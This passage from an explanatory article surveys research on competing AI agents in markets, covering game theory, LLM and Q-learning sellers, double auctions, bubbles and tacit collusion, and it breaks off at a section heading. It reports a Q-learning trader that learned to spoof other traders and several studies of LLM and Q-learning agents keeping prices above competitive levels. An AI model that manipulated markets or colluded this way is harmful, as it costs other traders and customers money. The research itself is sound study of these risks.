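# Strategic behaviour and manipulation among competing AI agents

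## What are competing AI agents, and what counts as manipulation?

An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. Firms and individuals use agents to set prices, place bids, trade shares and negotiate purchases, so their agents interact with others doing the same work for somebody else. Economists, computer scientists and AI safety researchers study these interactions, including whether some agents gain by misleading others. Much of their vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

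### Learning programs and language models

Many of the agents in this research are small learning programs. A pricing program of this sort holds a table with one number for every price it may charge in every situation it can recognise. The number estimates the profit that the price will bring there. The program charges a price, observes the profit and moves the estimate a little towards what it observed. Most of the time it picks the price with the highest estimate. Now and then it picks another at random, because otherwise it would never find out what the alternatives are worth. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, describes Q-learning, probably the most common method of this kind, which estimates

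Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

In this formula, s is the situation, a is the action, and R is the immediate reward. The sum is the average value V of the possible next situations s′, weighted by their probabilities. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. A rival affects the formula only through the prices the program can see and the profits it records. The formula has no term for the rival's plans or for the law.

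An LLM agent makes its decisions using a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from huge amounts of text and produces text in reply to a written prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary code that assembles the prompt, processes the answer, runs tools such as a web browser, records what has happened so far and calls the model again until the task is complete. An LLM agent can therefore read the rules of a market in plain English and send messages to its rivals without first learning by trial and error in that market. The drawback of this flexibility is that the agent's behaviour depends on the exact text in the prompt.

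An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, for example, the company's model Claude interviewed each participant about the items they had for sale, their asking prices and how they liked to negotiate. Anthropic gave each person a separate Claude agent with their answers in its standing instructions. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals, and the participants then met to swap the goods. Every agent ran on a model from the same family, yet a seller's agent and a buyer's agent had opposite aims on price.

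Competition of this kind comes from the instructions and would remain even if every agent served its principal perfectly. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, does not prevent conflict when each agent is aligned with a different person and those people's interests diverge. Giving the agents identical instructions does not help either, since two agents told to "win this contract" cannot both succeed. For a firm that delegates its bargaining, the test is therefore whether the agent advances the firm's interests, and an agent that concedes too much will fail it in every contract it handles. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) prefers this test to asking whether the agent bargains like a human.

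### A pricing game

Suppose two sellers offer the same product, and each must choose a high or a low price without knowing the other's choice.

| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller charges high** | 10 each | Seller 2, rival 14 |
| **Seller charges low** | Seller 14, rival 2 | 6 each |

The numbers are payoffs, meaning what each player gets from each combination of choices. Here, the payoffs are profits. A best response is the choice that earns a player the most, given what the others do. In this example, the best response is to charge a low price whatever the rival does. It earns 14 instead of 10 if the rival charges a high price, and 6 instead of 2 if the rival charges a low one.

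A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. In this game, the only equilibrium is for both sellers to charge low, although both would earn more if both charged high. Game theorists call any game with this ordering of payoffs a Prisoner's Dilemma, and they usually describe the high-high outcome as cooperation. The sellers' customers, however, do best when the sellers fail to cooperate. This is why Hammond and colleagues list collusion, which is cooperation where people want competition, as a separate kind of failure, alongside conflict between agents with different goals and miscoordination between agents with the same goal.

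The analysis changes when the same sellers meet repeatedly and can see each other's past prices, which makes this a repeated game. Let δ be the probability that another round follows the present one, and suppose each seller charges high until the other undercuts, then charges low from then on. Charging high throughout earns 10/(1 − δ) on average. Undercutting earns 14 once and 6 in every later round, for an average total of 14 + 6δ/(1 − δ). Charging high is at least as good whenever δ is one half or more. High prices can then be a Nash equilibrium even if the sellers never communicate, which is the theory behind tacit price collusion. Low prices in every round are also an equilibrium, and the theory doesn't determine which one occurs. If both sellers know which round is the last, they can't sustain high prices. Nobody can punish an undercut in the final round, so both undercut there. Charging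 high in the round before can't change that, so both undercut in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

LLM agents do not reliably follow this logic, and their behaviour depends heavily on the prompt. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents running on Google's Gemini Pro bid for shares of a fixed resource. Each agent received a share in proportion to its bid and paid what it had bid. With two agents, both bid 0.5 at the Nash equilibrium and each keeps a net 0.50. If both bid 0.1, the split is the same but each keeps 0.90. When told to maximise profit in the current round only, the agents settled at the equilibrium. When told to maximise their total over many rounds, they changed their bids very slowly, and the result depended on their starting bids. Yao and colleagues then added a hint that everyone would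 benefit if all bid lower, along with advice to signal with a low bid, match a rival's low bid and punish a high one. Over three successive runs of ten rounds, the agents approached the best joint outcome. Because that prompt nearly dictated the result, the experiment shows that Gemini Pro could carry out a cooperative strategy but gives much less evidence about whether it would have found one unaided. With more than two agents, cooperation also required each agent to see the others' individual bids.

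Agents that can write may also send each other messages before they act. Cheap talk is communication that does not directly affect payoffs, binds nobody and cannot be checked by an outsider. In a single round of the pricing game, a promise to charge high should have no effect, because a seller that believes the promise earns most by undercutting it. Talk is more useful when the players mainly need to make matching choices, because neither gains from lying. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) tested the effect on four small open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) in four repeated two-player games, each under six different descriptions. The agents switched their action between one round and the next 63.8% of the time without messages, and 18.9% of the time with a one-sentence message before play. Messages can therefore change what LLM agents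 do even when they leave the payoffs unchanged. Steadier play is not necessarily more cooperative, since two sellers that charge low in every round also never switch.

### Where strategy ends and manipulation begins

Undercutting a rival harms it, but this is ordinary strategy because the low price is genuine. Customers can buy at it and the rival can see it. Manipulation means gaining by distorting what others believe, what they learn, or what a collective rule receives as input. A seller manipulates if it falsely tells a rival that its costs have doubled, or if it misreports its preferences when the marketplace lets sellers vote on a fee. Manipulation is harder to recognise when it exploits a rival's learning. For example, a seller might cut its price for a month solely so that the rival's learning algorithm records bad results for high prices. Every price that month is genuine, and an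 observer who saw only the prices would call it competition.

Philosophers have not settled what counts as manipulation either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) describes theories on which manipulation bypasses reason, tricks its target or pressures it, and gives counterexamples to each. It also notes that trickery in games may not be wrong. Much bargaining resembles a game in this respect. In one of the entry's examples, a man who wants a hospital bed fakes a suicide attempt in front of a police officer, who believes him and takes him to a psychiatric ward. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but hospital rules oblige her to admit anyone the police bring in on those grounds, so the man gets what he wants from her by exploiting the rules. An insincere ballot works in much the same way, since it can succeed even if nobody is fooled.

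Some writers would not call that manipulation, and others would but defend it. Dowding and van Hees (2006) defend it in *In Praise of Manipulation*. They argue that a supporter of Ralph Nader who voted for Al Gore in 2000 to keep George W. Bush out was sincere in the way that matters, because the voter did want Gore to win among the candidates who could. They add that the chance to vote strategically gives people a reason to learn how the procedure works and what others want. They are troubled by unequal information and understanding, which is a large exception if one voter's agent runs on a far stronger model than another's. In voting theory, "manipulation" refers to a way of gaining, whether or not the gain is wrong.

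People also disagree about whether manipulation requires intention, and Byrd's experiment on spoofing is a good reason to leave intention out of the definition. In spoofing, a trader who owns shares places orders to buy more at slightly below the current price. Other traders mistake the orders for demand and bid the price up, and the trader then sells the shares and cancels the orders. Byrd placed a Q-learning agent in a simulated market with 1,010 other traders, ten of which forecast prices from the balance of open orders. The agent was rewarded for trading profit, less a small charge for each request to the exchange. When it could only buy, sell or wait, it earned a mean of $405 a day. Byrd then let it place buy orders just below the market price and cancel them. Its mean profit rose to between $23,644 and $120,997, depending on the size of the orders, and most of it came from the ten traders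 that used open orders to forecast prices. A detector that Byrd had trained on known spoofing gave the agent's behaviour an average score of 0.755 out of 1, compared with 0.000 for an honest fixed strategy.

Byrd had not programmed the agent to spoof, and its table of estimates contained nothing about deceiving anyone. A certain sequence of orders made money, so the estimates for those orders went up. The simulation made this easy because it allowed the necessary moves and included traders that spoofing could fool. But US law defines spoofing by the intent to cancel an order before it executes, and Byrd concluded that an agent like this one might break no rule, even though the other traders lost money.

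One could instead define intent so that programs can have it. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, which is about AI systems that manipulate people, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) say that a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this implies nothing about a mind. The definition suits an LLM agent that writes out a plan to mislead a buyer before doing it. It is hard to apply to a Q-learning agent's table of numbers, so a test of intent might count the same sequence of orders as manipulation when an LLM agent places it but not when a Q-learning agent does. Their other proposed criteria for manipulation also have problems. A system can have an incentive that it never acts on, people are poor judges of whether something influenced them covertly, and some influences that look manipulative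 help their target. A definition by effect avoids most of these problems and also suits prevention. When Byrd cut the agent's reward in proportion to the score from a detector that read only the type and direction of the orders, the average score fell to 0.072 and the agent still earned about $20,000 a day.

### How to read the evidence

Most experiments on competing agents are simulations in which researchers write the rules, payoffs and prompts, and every participant is a program. Researchers can therefore make comparisons that would be impossible in a real market. But a result may come from the wording of the experiment rather than the strategic situation, and this risk is large with LLM agents.

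Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, measured how prompt formatting affects cooperation in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, which has the same structure as the pricing game. Both players ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the prompt described each as a strategic player out to maximise its own payoff. The players cooperated 98.2% of the time when that description was in plain prose, but 23.0% of the time when the same content was a descriptive bullet list. Both figures are averages over 30 runs. In the pricing game, the prose prompt would correspond to two sellers that almost never undercut each other, and the bullet list to something close to a price war.

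The effect of layout varied by model. The largest shift was 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Other changes mattered less, and presenting the history of play differently moved GPT-5.2 by at most 6.2 points. Interaction between agents increased the effect in three of the four models, probably because each agent's move becomes part of the other's next prompt, so a small early difference can grow. Against opponents with fixed strategies, changing prose to bullets moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27.1 points, roughly a third of the effect when two copies played each other. In DeepSeek-V3.2, interaction reduced the effect. All four developers have since released newer models, whose sensitivity would have to be measured separately.

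A reasonable reply to results like these is that no well-defined population of all possible prompts exists to sample from, and that a slight rewording can turn one game into another, as *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) points out. The paper proposes judging results by their stability under a fixed design and across meaningful variations, and its own findings held across repeated games and when its analysis left out each model in turn. Nobody should expect a result to survive every paraphrase, but switching from prose to bullet points does not change the game, and leaving out models one at a time cannot reveal a fault in a prompt that all of them share. Testing several models is still valuable. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026), which varied the agents' roles, the visibility of payoffs and the model in four-agent games, notes that strategic behaviour differs between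 model families independently of their size. This limits what any experiment can establish about LLMs in general.

How much checking a result needs depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) recommends modest checks when a simulation is used only to suggest that something is possible, stronger ones when it is used to explain why something happens, and the strongest when it is used to guide policy. By that standard, Byrd's finding is enough to show that profit-seeking alone can produce spoofing, because this requires only one market in which it happens. Estimating how often trading agents spoof on real exchanges would require evidence from those exchanges.

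## Do AI traders reach the prices that economic theory predicts?

Economists usually judge a market against its competitive equilibrium, the price at which buyers want to buy as much as sellers want to sell. A market can reach this price without any trader knowing it in advance. Whether it does depends on the market's rules and on who is trading. Researchers have tested this with people, programs that bid at random, and LLM agents.

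### A small double auction

In a double auction, buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices, and a trade happens as soon as one side meets the other's price. Most of the world's large financial exchanges work this way. Suppose four buyers each want one unit of a good and four sellers each have one to sell. A buyer's value is what the unit is worth to that buyer, and a seller's cost is the lowest price the seller can accept without making a loss.

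| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Buyers' values** | $10 | $8 | $6 | $4 |
| **Sellers' costs** | $2 | $4 | $6 | $8 |

At $6, three buyers are willing to buy and three sellers are willing to sell, so $6 is the clearing price. At $7 there would be three willing sellers but only two buyers, and at $5 there would be too few sellers. Each trade creates a gain equal to the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, and the price only affects how they share it. If the first three buyers trade with the first three sellers, the gains are $8 + $4 + $0 = $12, the most this market can produce.

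Efficiency is the gain that traders achieve, divided by that maximum. Suppose the $4 buyer buys early from the $2 seller. The $10 buyer then buys from the $4 seller and the $8 buyer from the $6 seller, which leaves a $6 buyer and an $8 seller who cannot agree. The gains are $2 + $6 + $2 = $10, and efficiency is 83%. Holding out for a better price can also lower efficiency. If only the $10 buyer and the $2 seller reach a deal before the market closes, efficiency is 67%.

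Smith (1962), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, ran markets of this kind with people who each knew only their own value or cost. Prices moved towards the equilibrium within a few rounds. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced the people with programs that submitted random bids and offers. The programs learned nothing and had no goal, but the rules stopped them from buying above their value or selling below their cost. They still achieved close to 100% of the possible gains from trade, which suggests that these markets can be efficient without shrewd traders.

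The example suggests why random bidding can be efficient. The $10 buyer can afford to buy from any of the four sellers, while the $4 buyer can afford only two, so random bidding tends to match the traders with the most to gain. High efficiency in a double auction is therefore weak evidence of intelligent trading. Low efficiency is more informative, because it suggests that the traders are doing worse than they would by bidding at random.

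### LLM agents in a double auction

Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated Smith's experiment with LLM agents. Each market had 11 buyers and 11 sellers, with values and costs from $0.75 to $3.25, which gives an equilibrium of six trades at $2.00. In each of five rounds, the market program picked a random agent up to 300 times and let it post a price. Each new price had to improve on the best standing bid or ask. The researchers ran ten markets for each of three models, with all 22 agents in a market using the same model. The price spread in the table is the standard deviation of prices around the equilibrium, as a percentage of the equilibrium price.

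| Traders | Trades, round 5 | Average price, round 5 | Price spread, rounds 1 and 5 | Efficiency, rounds 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 27.6%, 11.7% | 79%, 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 24.7%, 28.1% | 83%, 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 20.1%, 15.6% | 47%, 67% |
| People (Smith) | 6 | $2.03 | 11.8%, 3.5% | not given |

Only GPT-5.4 mini, the smallest of the three models, followed the human pattern of prices that settle round by round. The average price is a poor test on its own. In the first round, GPT-5.4's average price was exactly $2.00, yet its markets averaged only 2.6 trades and achieved less than half of the possible gains.

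The problem was mostly too much patience. Agents usually improved on the standing price by a single cent, which protects the profit on a trade but delays it. GPT-5.4 agents mostly waited until the gap between the best bid and the best ask had almost closed, and many rounds ended before that happened. Gemini agents accepted a gap of about $0.50 on average. Among GPT-5.4 mini agents, nearly 40% of the buyers' improvements exceeded $0.25, while more than 90% of the sellers' were one cent. Waiting can benefit one trader when others are willing to concede, but a market of 22 copies of a patient model has no such traders.

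Struski and colleagues acknowledge that a higher limit on turns might have allowed more trades. The prompt mentioned a cap on orders without giving its size, so the agents had little basis for judging how long they could wait. Still, traders miss out on gains while prices converge slowly, and Smith's traders reached equilibrium in five rounds. The result also makes collusion harder to identify in double auctions, since a price away from equilibrium may only mean that the agents never found it.

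### Firms that choose quantities

*Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction* reports that people in a double auction reach the equilibrium even when they know everyone's values and costs, but that market power consistently pulls their prices away from it. Market power is a trader's ability to move the price, for instance by selling less. Every firm in Cournot competition has market power, because each firm chooses how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises.

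Suppose two firms produce quantities x and y at no cost, and the price is 15 − x − y. The first firm's profit is x(15 − x − y), which is highest when

x = (15 − y) / 2

This is the firm's best response to y. The second firm's best response has the same form, and each firm is best responding to the other only when both produce 5. At this Nash equilibrium, the price is 5 and each firm earns a profit of 25. The outcome is less competitive than the double auction benchmark, where the price would fall to cost, which is zero here. Both firms would earn more, about 28.1 each, if they each produced 3.75. But as in the pricing game, each firm is tempted to deviate. If its rival produces 3.75, a firm earns most by producing 5.625, which gives it 31.6 and leaves the rival 21.1.

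*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) tested older models, mainly GPT-4, between August 2024 and March 2025. The firms in its experiments also chose how much to invest in cutting costs. GPT-4 settled at the equilibrium in all three runs against a program that always played the equilibrium, and in all three runs against a program that played the best response to the previous period. When two GPT-4 agents competed, however, they held back output, in some runs to about half the equilibrium level. Over nine runs of 300 periods, average prices ranged from about 10% to more than 80% above equilibrium.

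With five firms of different sizes, average prices were 12% to 32% above equilibrium. The four larger firms restricted output while the smallest, with 5% of the market, produced more than its equilibrium quantity and at times more than doubled its profit. Replacing the two largest firms, which together held 60% of the market, with best-response programs brought prices almost back to equilibrium.

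Deshpande and Jacobson conclude that the agents colluded deliberately, without communicating. They argue that GPT-4 could find the equilibrium against other opponents, that it chose nearly optimal investments throughout, and that best-response play would have restored the equilibrium within about three steps from any point in the two-firm runs. This evidence makes incompetence less likely but does not rule it out. The prompt gave each agent its equilibrium output as the previous period's figure, so an agent could settle there without discovering much. Two agents that are both experimenting also give each other much noisier feedback than a fixed program does. A more direct test is to make one firm deviate from the apparent collusion and see whether the other punishes it.

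Yao and colleagues ran such a test with Gemini Pro, using the profit formula above. Both agents began with an output of 5. One cut its output to 4 in the second round, and by the fifth both were producing 3.75. The researchers then set the rival's output to 5.625, and the agent raised its own to 5. When they set the rival's output to 2.5, the agent went back to 3.75. Cooperation broke down only near the end, when one agent raised its output to 4.5 in the ninth round and the other produced 5.25, its exact best response, in the last. In theory, agents that know which round is last should not cooperate in any round.

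The paper explains this behaviour by fairness, which appears often in the agents' written reasoning. Its model gives each agent the payoff

V = own profit + θ · (rival's profit) − (γ/2) · (x − y)²

where θ is the weight on the rival's profit and γ is the weight on keeping the two quantities equal. An output of 3.75 each fits θ = 1, as if each agent cared about its rival's profit as much as its own. A selfish agent that expected retaliation would choose the same quantities, though, and the breakdown in the last round fits selfishness better, since an agent that valued fairness for its own sake would have no reason to stop. Fairness has better support from games with more than two agents. The agents cooperated when they could see each rival's output but behaved erratically when they saw only the total, even though the total is all that affects profit. The paper does not state which of its prompts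 produced the two-agent run, and one of them coached agents to cooperate.

### Asset markets and bubbles

Buyers of a share can resell it, unlike buyers of the goods in Smith's auction, so its price depends partly on what traders think others will pay later. A bubble is a period in which the price rises far above the asset's fundamental value, which is what its future income is worth.

*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) used a market in which a share's fundamental value was always 14. Each share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 per round, with equal probability, and cash earned 5% interest. The value stayed at 14 because the average dividend, 0.7, equals the interest on 14 units of cash, and the experimenters bought back every share for 14 at the end. Each market had 20 agents running on the same model. The typical (root-mean-square) gap between price and value was about 0.7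 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.9 for GPT-4o and 5.1 for GPT-3.5. In 19 markets with human traders, the average price was off by about 21. The paper concluded that LLM agents trade more rationally than people and are poor stand-ins for them.

That conclusion has not held up well for LLM agents in general. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) tested 14 models in nearly the same market, with 20 rounds instead of 30. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed by about 4.3 and GPT-4o by about 5.3, roughly six times as much as before, even though the models were told in the prompt that the share was always worth exactly 14. The cause is unclear, but the gap is a reason not to treat either figure as a property of the model. Differences between models were even larger. Llama 3.1 70B missed by about 10.7 and its successor, Llama 3.3 70B, by about 0.2.

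The agents knew the value, so ignorance cannot explain their bubbles. After a price rise they forecast further rises, and when the price was above 14 they wrote more in their plans about buying to resell at a higher price. Ouyang and Sui then varied the instructions. Prices (apparently averages) were 16.96 under the original prompt, 22.02 when the prompt encouraged agents to ride a bubble, and 15.44 when it discouraged them. Ouyang and Sui propose that regulators could require such stabilising instructions. Every trader in the experiment received the same instruction, but in a real market each firm would have to accept one that might lose it money while rivals rode the bubble.

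Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 models, some of them newer, in a market where agents only forecast prices. Six agents predicted the next period's price, and the current price followed from their average forecast:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

The fundamental value is 60. If all six agents forecast a price of 60, the price is 60. If they all forecast 100, the price is about 98, so a forecast far above the fundamental value is nearly correct when every agent makes it. Agents earned more the closer their forecasts were to the actual price, and nothing if they missed by more than 7.

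When all six agents ran on the same model, prices stayed at or very near 60 with GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash. With o3, o3-mini, Qwen3-14B or OLMo 3 Think, every run produced a bubble, which the paper defines as a price above 300 for at least three periods. People had produced bubbles in five of six markets. Most of the other models formed no bubbles but made systematically biased forecasts.

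The stable models did not always stabilise a mixed market. When Saxena and colleagues put six different models together, only two of which formed bubbles on their own, bubbles appeared in about half of 50 runs. In another test, they placed a single GPT-5 Mini or Gemini 3 Flash agent among five agents running on Qwen3-14B. Both models started by forecasting 60 and then began to follow the trend, which was sensible because a forecast of 60 earns nothing when the price is 500. Gemini went further by predicting the other agents' forecasts. It earned an average of 535.5 per period, against 387.9 for the Qwen agents around it, and the bubbles in its markets rose and burst faster. GPT-5 Mini earned 320.1 and slowed the bubbles' rise.

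Gemini had an unusual advantage because it identified the published experiment behind the design, and its reasoning sometimes referred to the price formula, which the prompt had not given. No model predicted how high the bubbles would go, so none was simply reproducing the original results. But Gemini's perfect record in Gemini-only markets may be partly due to training data about the experiment.

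### Which markets came out competitive

None of these rules produced competitive prices with every model. The double auction came close with GPT-5.4 mini, but not with GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The safeguard that made random traders efficient therefore does not protect a market from traders that wait too long. In Cournot markets, GPT-4 reached the equilibrium when its opponents kept playing equilibrium quantities or best responses, but it restricted output when it played against itself. Some models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, kept asset prices near fundamental value when they traded only with copies of themselves, but prices could move away from that value when other models joined. Testing a model against copies of itself is therefore a poor guide to how it will trade in a market where the agents belong to several owners. The newest models in these experiments date from early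 2026, and later models may trade differently.

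## Do AI sellers keep prices high without agreeing to?

Most research on AI sellers uses Bertrand competition, in which each seller chooses a price and customers decide where to buy, rather than Cournot competition, in which firms choose quantities. If the products are identical and the sellers have the same cost, competition drives the price down to that cost, because a seller that charges more loses every customer to a rival that charges a cent less. Tacit collusion occurs when sellers keep prices above the competitive level without making an agreement or exchanging messages.

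### Competitive prices, monopoly prices and the profit index

Many experiments use products that differ a little, so a cheaper rival takes some of a seller's customers but not all. The usual formula for the share of potential customers who buy from seller i is

q_i = exp((2 − p_i) / 0.25) / [1 + Σ exp((2 − p_j) / 0.25)]

where p is a price, the sum covers all the sellers, and the 1 stands for customers who buy nothing. Each unit costs 1 to make. The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium price of a single round, and the monopoly price is the one that maximises the sellers' combined profit. The four-seller figures below are from Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*.

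| | Two sellers | Four sellers |
|---|---|---|
| **Competitive price** | 1.47 | 1.33 |
| **Monopoly price** | 1.92 | 2.05 |
| **Competitive profit per seller** | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| **Monopoly profit per seller** | 0.34 | 0.20 |

Researchers often summarise the outcome with a profit index:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 when sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 when they earn the monopoly profit. Two sellers that earn 0.30 each have an index of 0.67. The index can be low even when prices are high. Two sellers that both charge 2.31 earn only about 0.24 each, because many customers buy nothing at that price. Their index is below 0.2, even though they charge more than a monopolist would.

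### When the threat of a price war is enough

Suppose n sellers of identical products share the monopoly profit M equally, and all of them will cut their prices to cost forever if anyone undercuts. Let δ be the discount factor, which is the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. It enters the algebra in the same way as the probability of another round did in the earlier pricing game. A seller that keeps its price high earns M/n in every period. A seller that undercuts by a cent takes the whole market once, for a profit of almost M, and earns nothing afterwards. Keeping the price high is at least as profitable when

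(M/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ M, which means δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

To keep prices high without an agreement, sellers need a discount factor of at least 1/2 if there are two of them and 3/4 if there are four. Each extra seller reduces everyone's share of the monopoly profit, while the reward for undercutting stays the same.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, give a more general condition. If a seller earns C by keeping its price high, D by undercutting and P during a price war, then

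δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − P)

When the sellers' products differ slightly, the threshold is about 0.39 for two sellers and 0.56 for four. These thresholds are lower than for identical products because a seller that undercuts the others no longer wins every customer.

A threat also depends on sellers noticing when a rival undercuts them. If two sellers of identical products each detect a price cut with probability ρ, the condition becomes δ ≥ 1/(1 + ρ). The threshold rises from 1/2 when they always notice to 2/3 when they notice half the time, and no seller is patient enough when they never notice. As in the earlier pricing game, sellers that meet these conditions may still charge low prices, so researchers have to run the markets to see what prices they charge.

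### How Q-learning sellers learned to retaliate

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) ran the best-known early test in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They placed Q-learning programs in the market described above and let them set prices over and over. Each program kept the kind of table described earlier, in which the situation, or state, was the pair of prices that the two sellers had charged in the last period. It tried random prices less and less often as training went on. In the version that Keppo and colleagues later rebuilt, a program that charged price p in state s and earned a profit of π updated its estimate as follows:

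Q(s, p) ← 0.85 · Q(s, p) + 0.15 · [π + 0.95 · max Q(s′, p′)]

Here 0.15 is the learning rate, 0.95 is the discount factor, and the last term is the highest estimate in the new state s′. Suppose the old estimate is 6.00, the profit is 0.34 and the highest estimate in the new state is 6.40. The bracket equals 0.34 + 0.95 × 6.40 = 6.42, so the new estimate is 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × 6.42, or about 6.06.

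Because the state includes the rival's last price, a seller's table of estimates can contain a threat that nobody programmed. The highest estimate may be for a high price when both sellers charged high prices in the last period, but for a low price when the rival has just undercut.

Calvano and colleagues trained the programs until their preferred price in every state had stayed the same for 100,000 periods. Prices settled above the competitive level. The researchers then forced one program to cut its price and let both programs respond. The rival cut its price as well, and over several periods the two prices climbed back towards their old level. This response is much better evidence of collusion than the high prices alone, because a failure to discover undercutting would not explain why the programs started a price war and then ended it.

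### Objections to the Q-learning result

The programs needed about a million periods to learn. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) notes that German petrol prices change about once an hour, so learning at that pace would take more than a century. It argues that more advanced algorithms can learn much faster. In some of its runs, they reached collusive prices at which each seller was best responding to the other. A firm could also train its program in a simulation before using it. But *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, describes research in which collusion broke down when trained programs moved from their training environment to a market. It also finds little evidence that firms use Q-learning to set prices.

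Another objection is that the programs were copies of one another. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), an earlier review, describes a test that paired a Q-learner with a deep Q-network, which uses a neural network instead of a table of values. The deep Q-network learned faster and exploited the Q-learner instead of colluding with it.

The most serious objection is that apparent collusion may be failed learning. While its rival is still experimenting, a program gets erratic results from undercutting and may underestimate how profitable it is. If it then stops experimenting, it never corrects the mistake. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that Q-learners that experiment enough do not collude, and it warns against equating high algorithmic prices with collusion.

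The forced price cut answers this objection for the programs that Calvano and colleagues tested, but other programs can keep prices high without any threat of retaliation. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which two copies of an algorithm called UCB set prices near the maximum. UCB learns only from its own profits, so it cannot retaliate against a rival's price.

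Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024) found both kinds of behaviour among trading programs in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, a Wharton School paper. Their Q-learning programs traded an asset whose value they knew better than the rest of the market. Heavy trading on such knowledge moves the price towards the true value and removes the profit, so the programs earn the most as a group when each trades sparingly. They learned to do this without communicating.

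When there was little random trading by others, the programs sustained their profits through the threat of retaliation. If an unusual price movement revealed that someone had traded too heavily, the programs responded by trading heavily themselves. When there was a lot of random trading, prices revealed too little for this to work, but the programs still traded sparingly because they all shared a bias in how they learned. After a large order lost money by chance, a program gave that action a low estimate and rarely tried it again, so the estimate stayed too low. A regulator that looked only for retaliation would miss the second case, even though other investors lose in both.

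### LLM agents as sellers

An LLM agent can start setting prices without a million periods of training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents into Calvano and colleagues' market for 300 periods. Each agent saw both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and its own notes from the previous period. The researchers told each agent the unit cost but not the demand formula, and instructed it to seek the highest possible long-run profit. They did not mention collusion or reveal that the rival was a program. They collected the main data in December 2023 and January 2024 and revised the paper in August 2026.

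Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, a profit prompt and an undercutting prompt, with 21 runs each. Both told the agent to explore many pricing strategies. The profit prompt added that it should not undermine profitability. The undercutting prompt allowed risky or aggressive experiments and reminded the agent that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Prices were above the competitive level with both prompts. With the undercutting prompt, they averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. The profit prompt led to significantly higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits close to the monopoly level. The reminder told the agents nothing new, since agents with the profit prompt also answered correctly when asked whether lower prices usually increase sales.

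To find out why the agents avoided price cuts, the researchers went back to early periods of finished runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged 0.039 more on average, about 5% of the difference between the monopoly price and cost. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by a similar amount. Both effects were small compared with how far prices were above the competitive level. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, though in 221 of those the agent leaned towards avoiding one.

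The agents also retaliated only mildly. When a rival cut its price by 10 cents, agents with the profit prompt cut theirs by about 1 cent in the next period, and agents with the undercutting prompt by about a fifth of a cent. These are averages over ordinary price movements, and a large deliberate cut might provoke a stronger response. But in 21 runs that paired the two prompts, the agent with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more than its rival, so the agents probably overestimated the danger of a price war.

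Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. The profit prompt again led to higher prices, with 76% of runs ending above the competitive price, compared with 29% for the undercutting prompt. The average price with the undercutting prompt was below the competitive level, so the earlier finding that prices are high under both prompts did not hold for this model. Fish and colleagues repeated their own test with GPT-5.2 in February 2026 and again found prices above the competitive level, so collusive pricing is not limited to older models.

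### Dividing up the market

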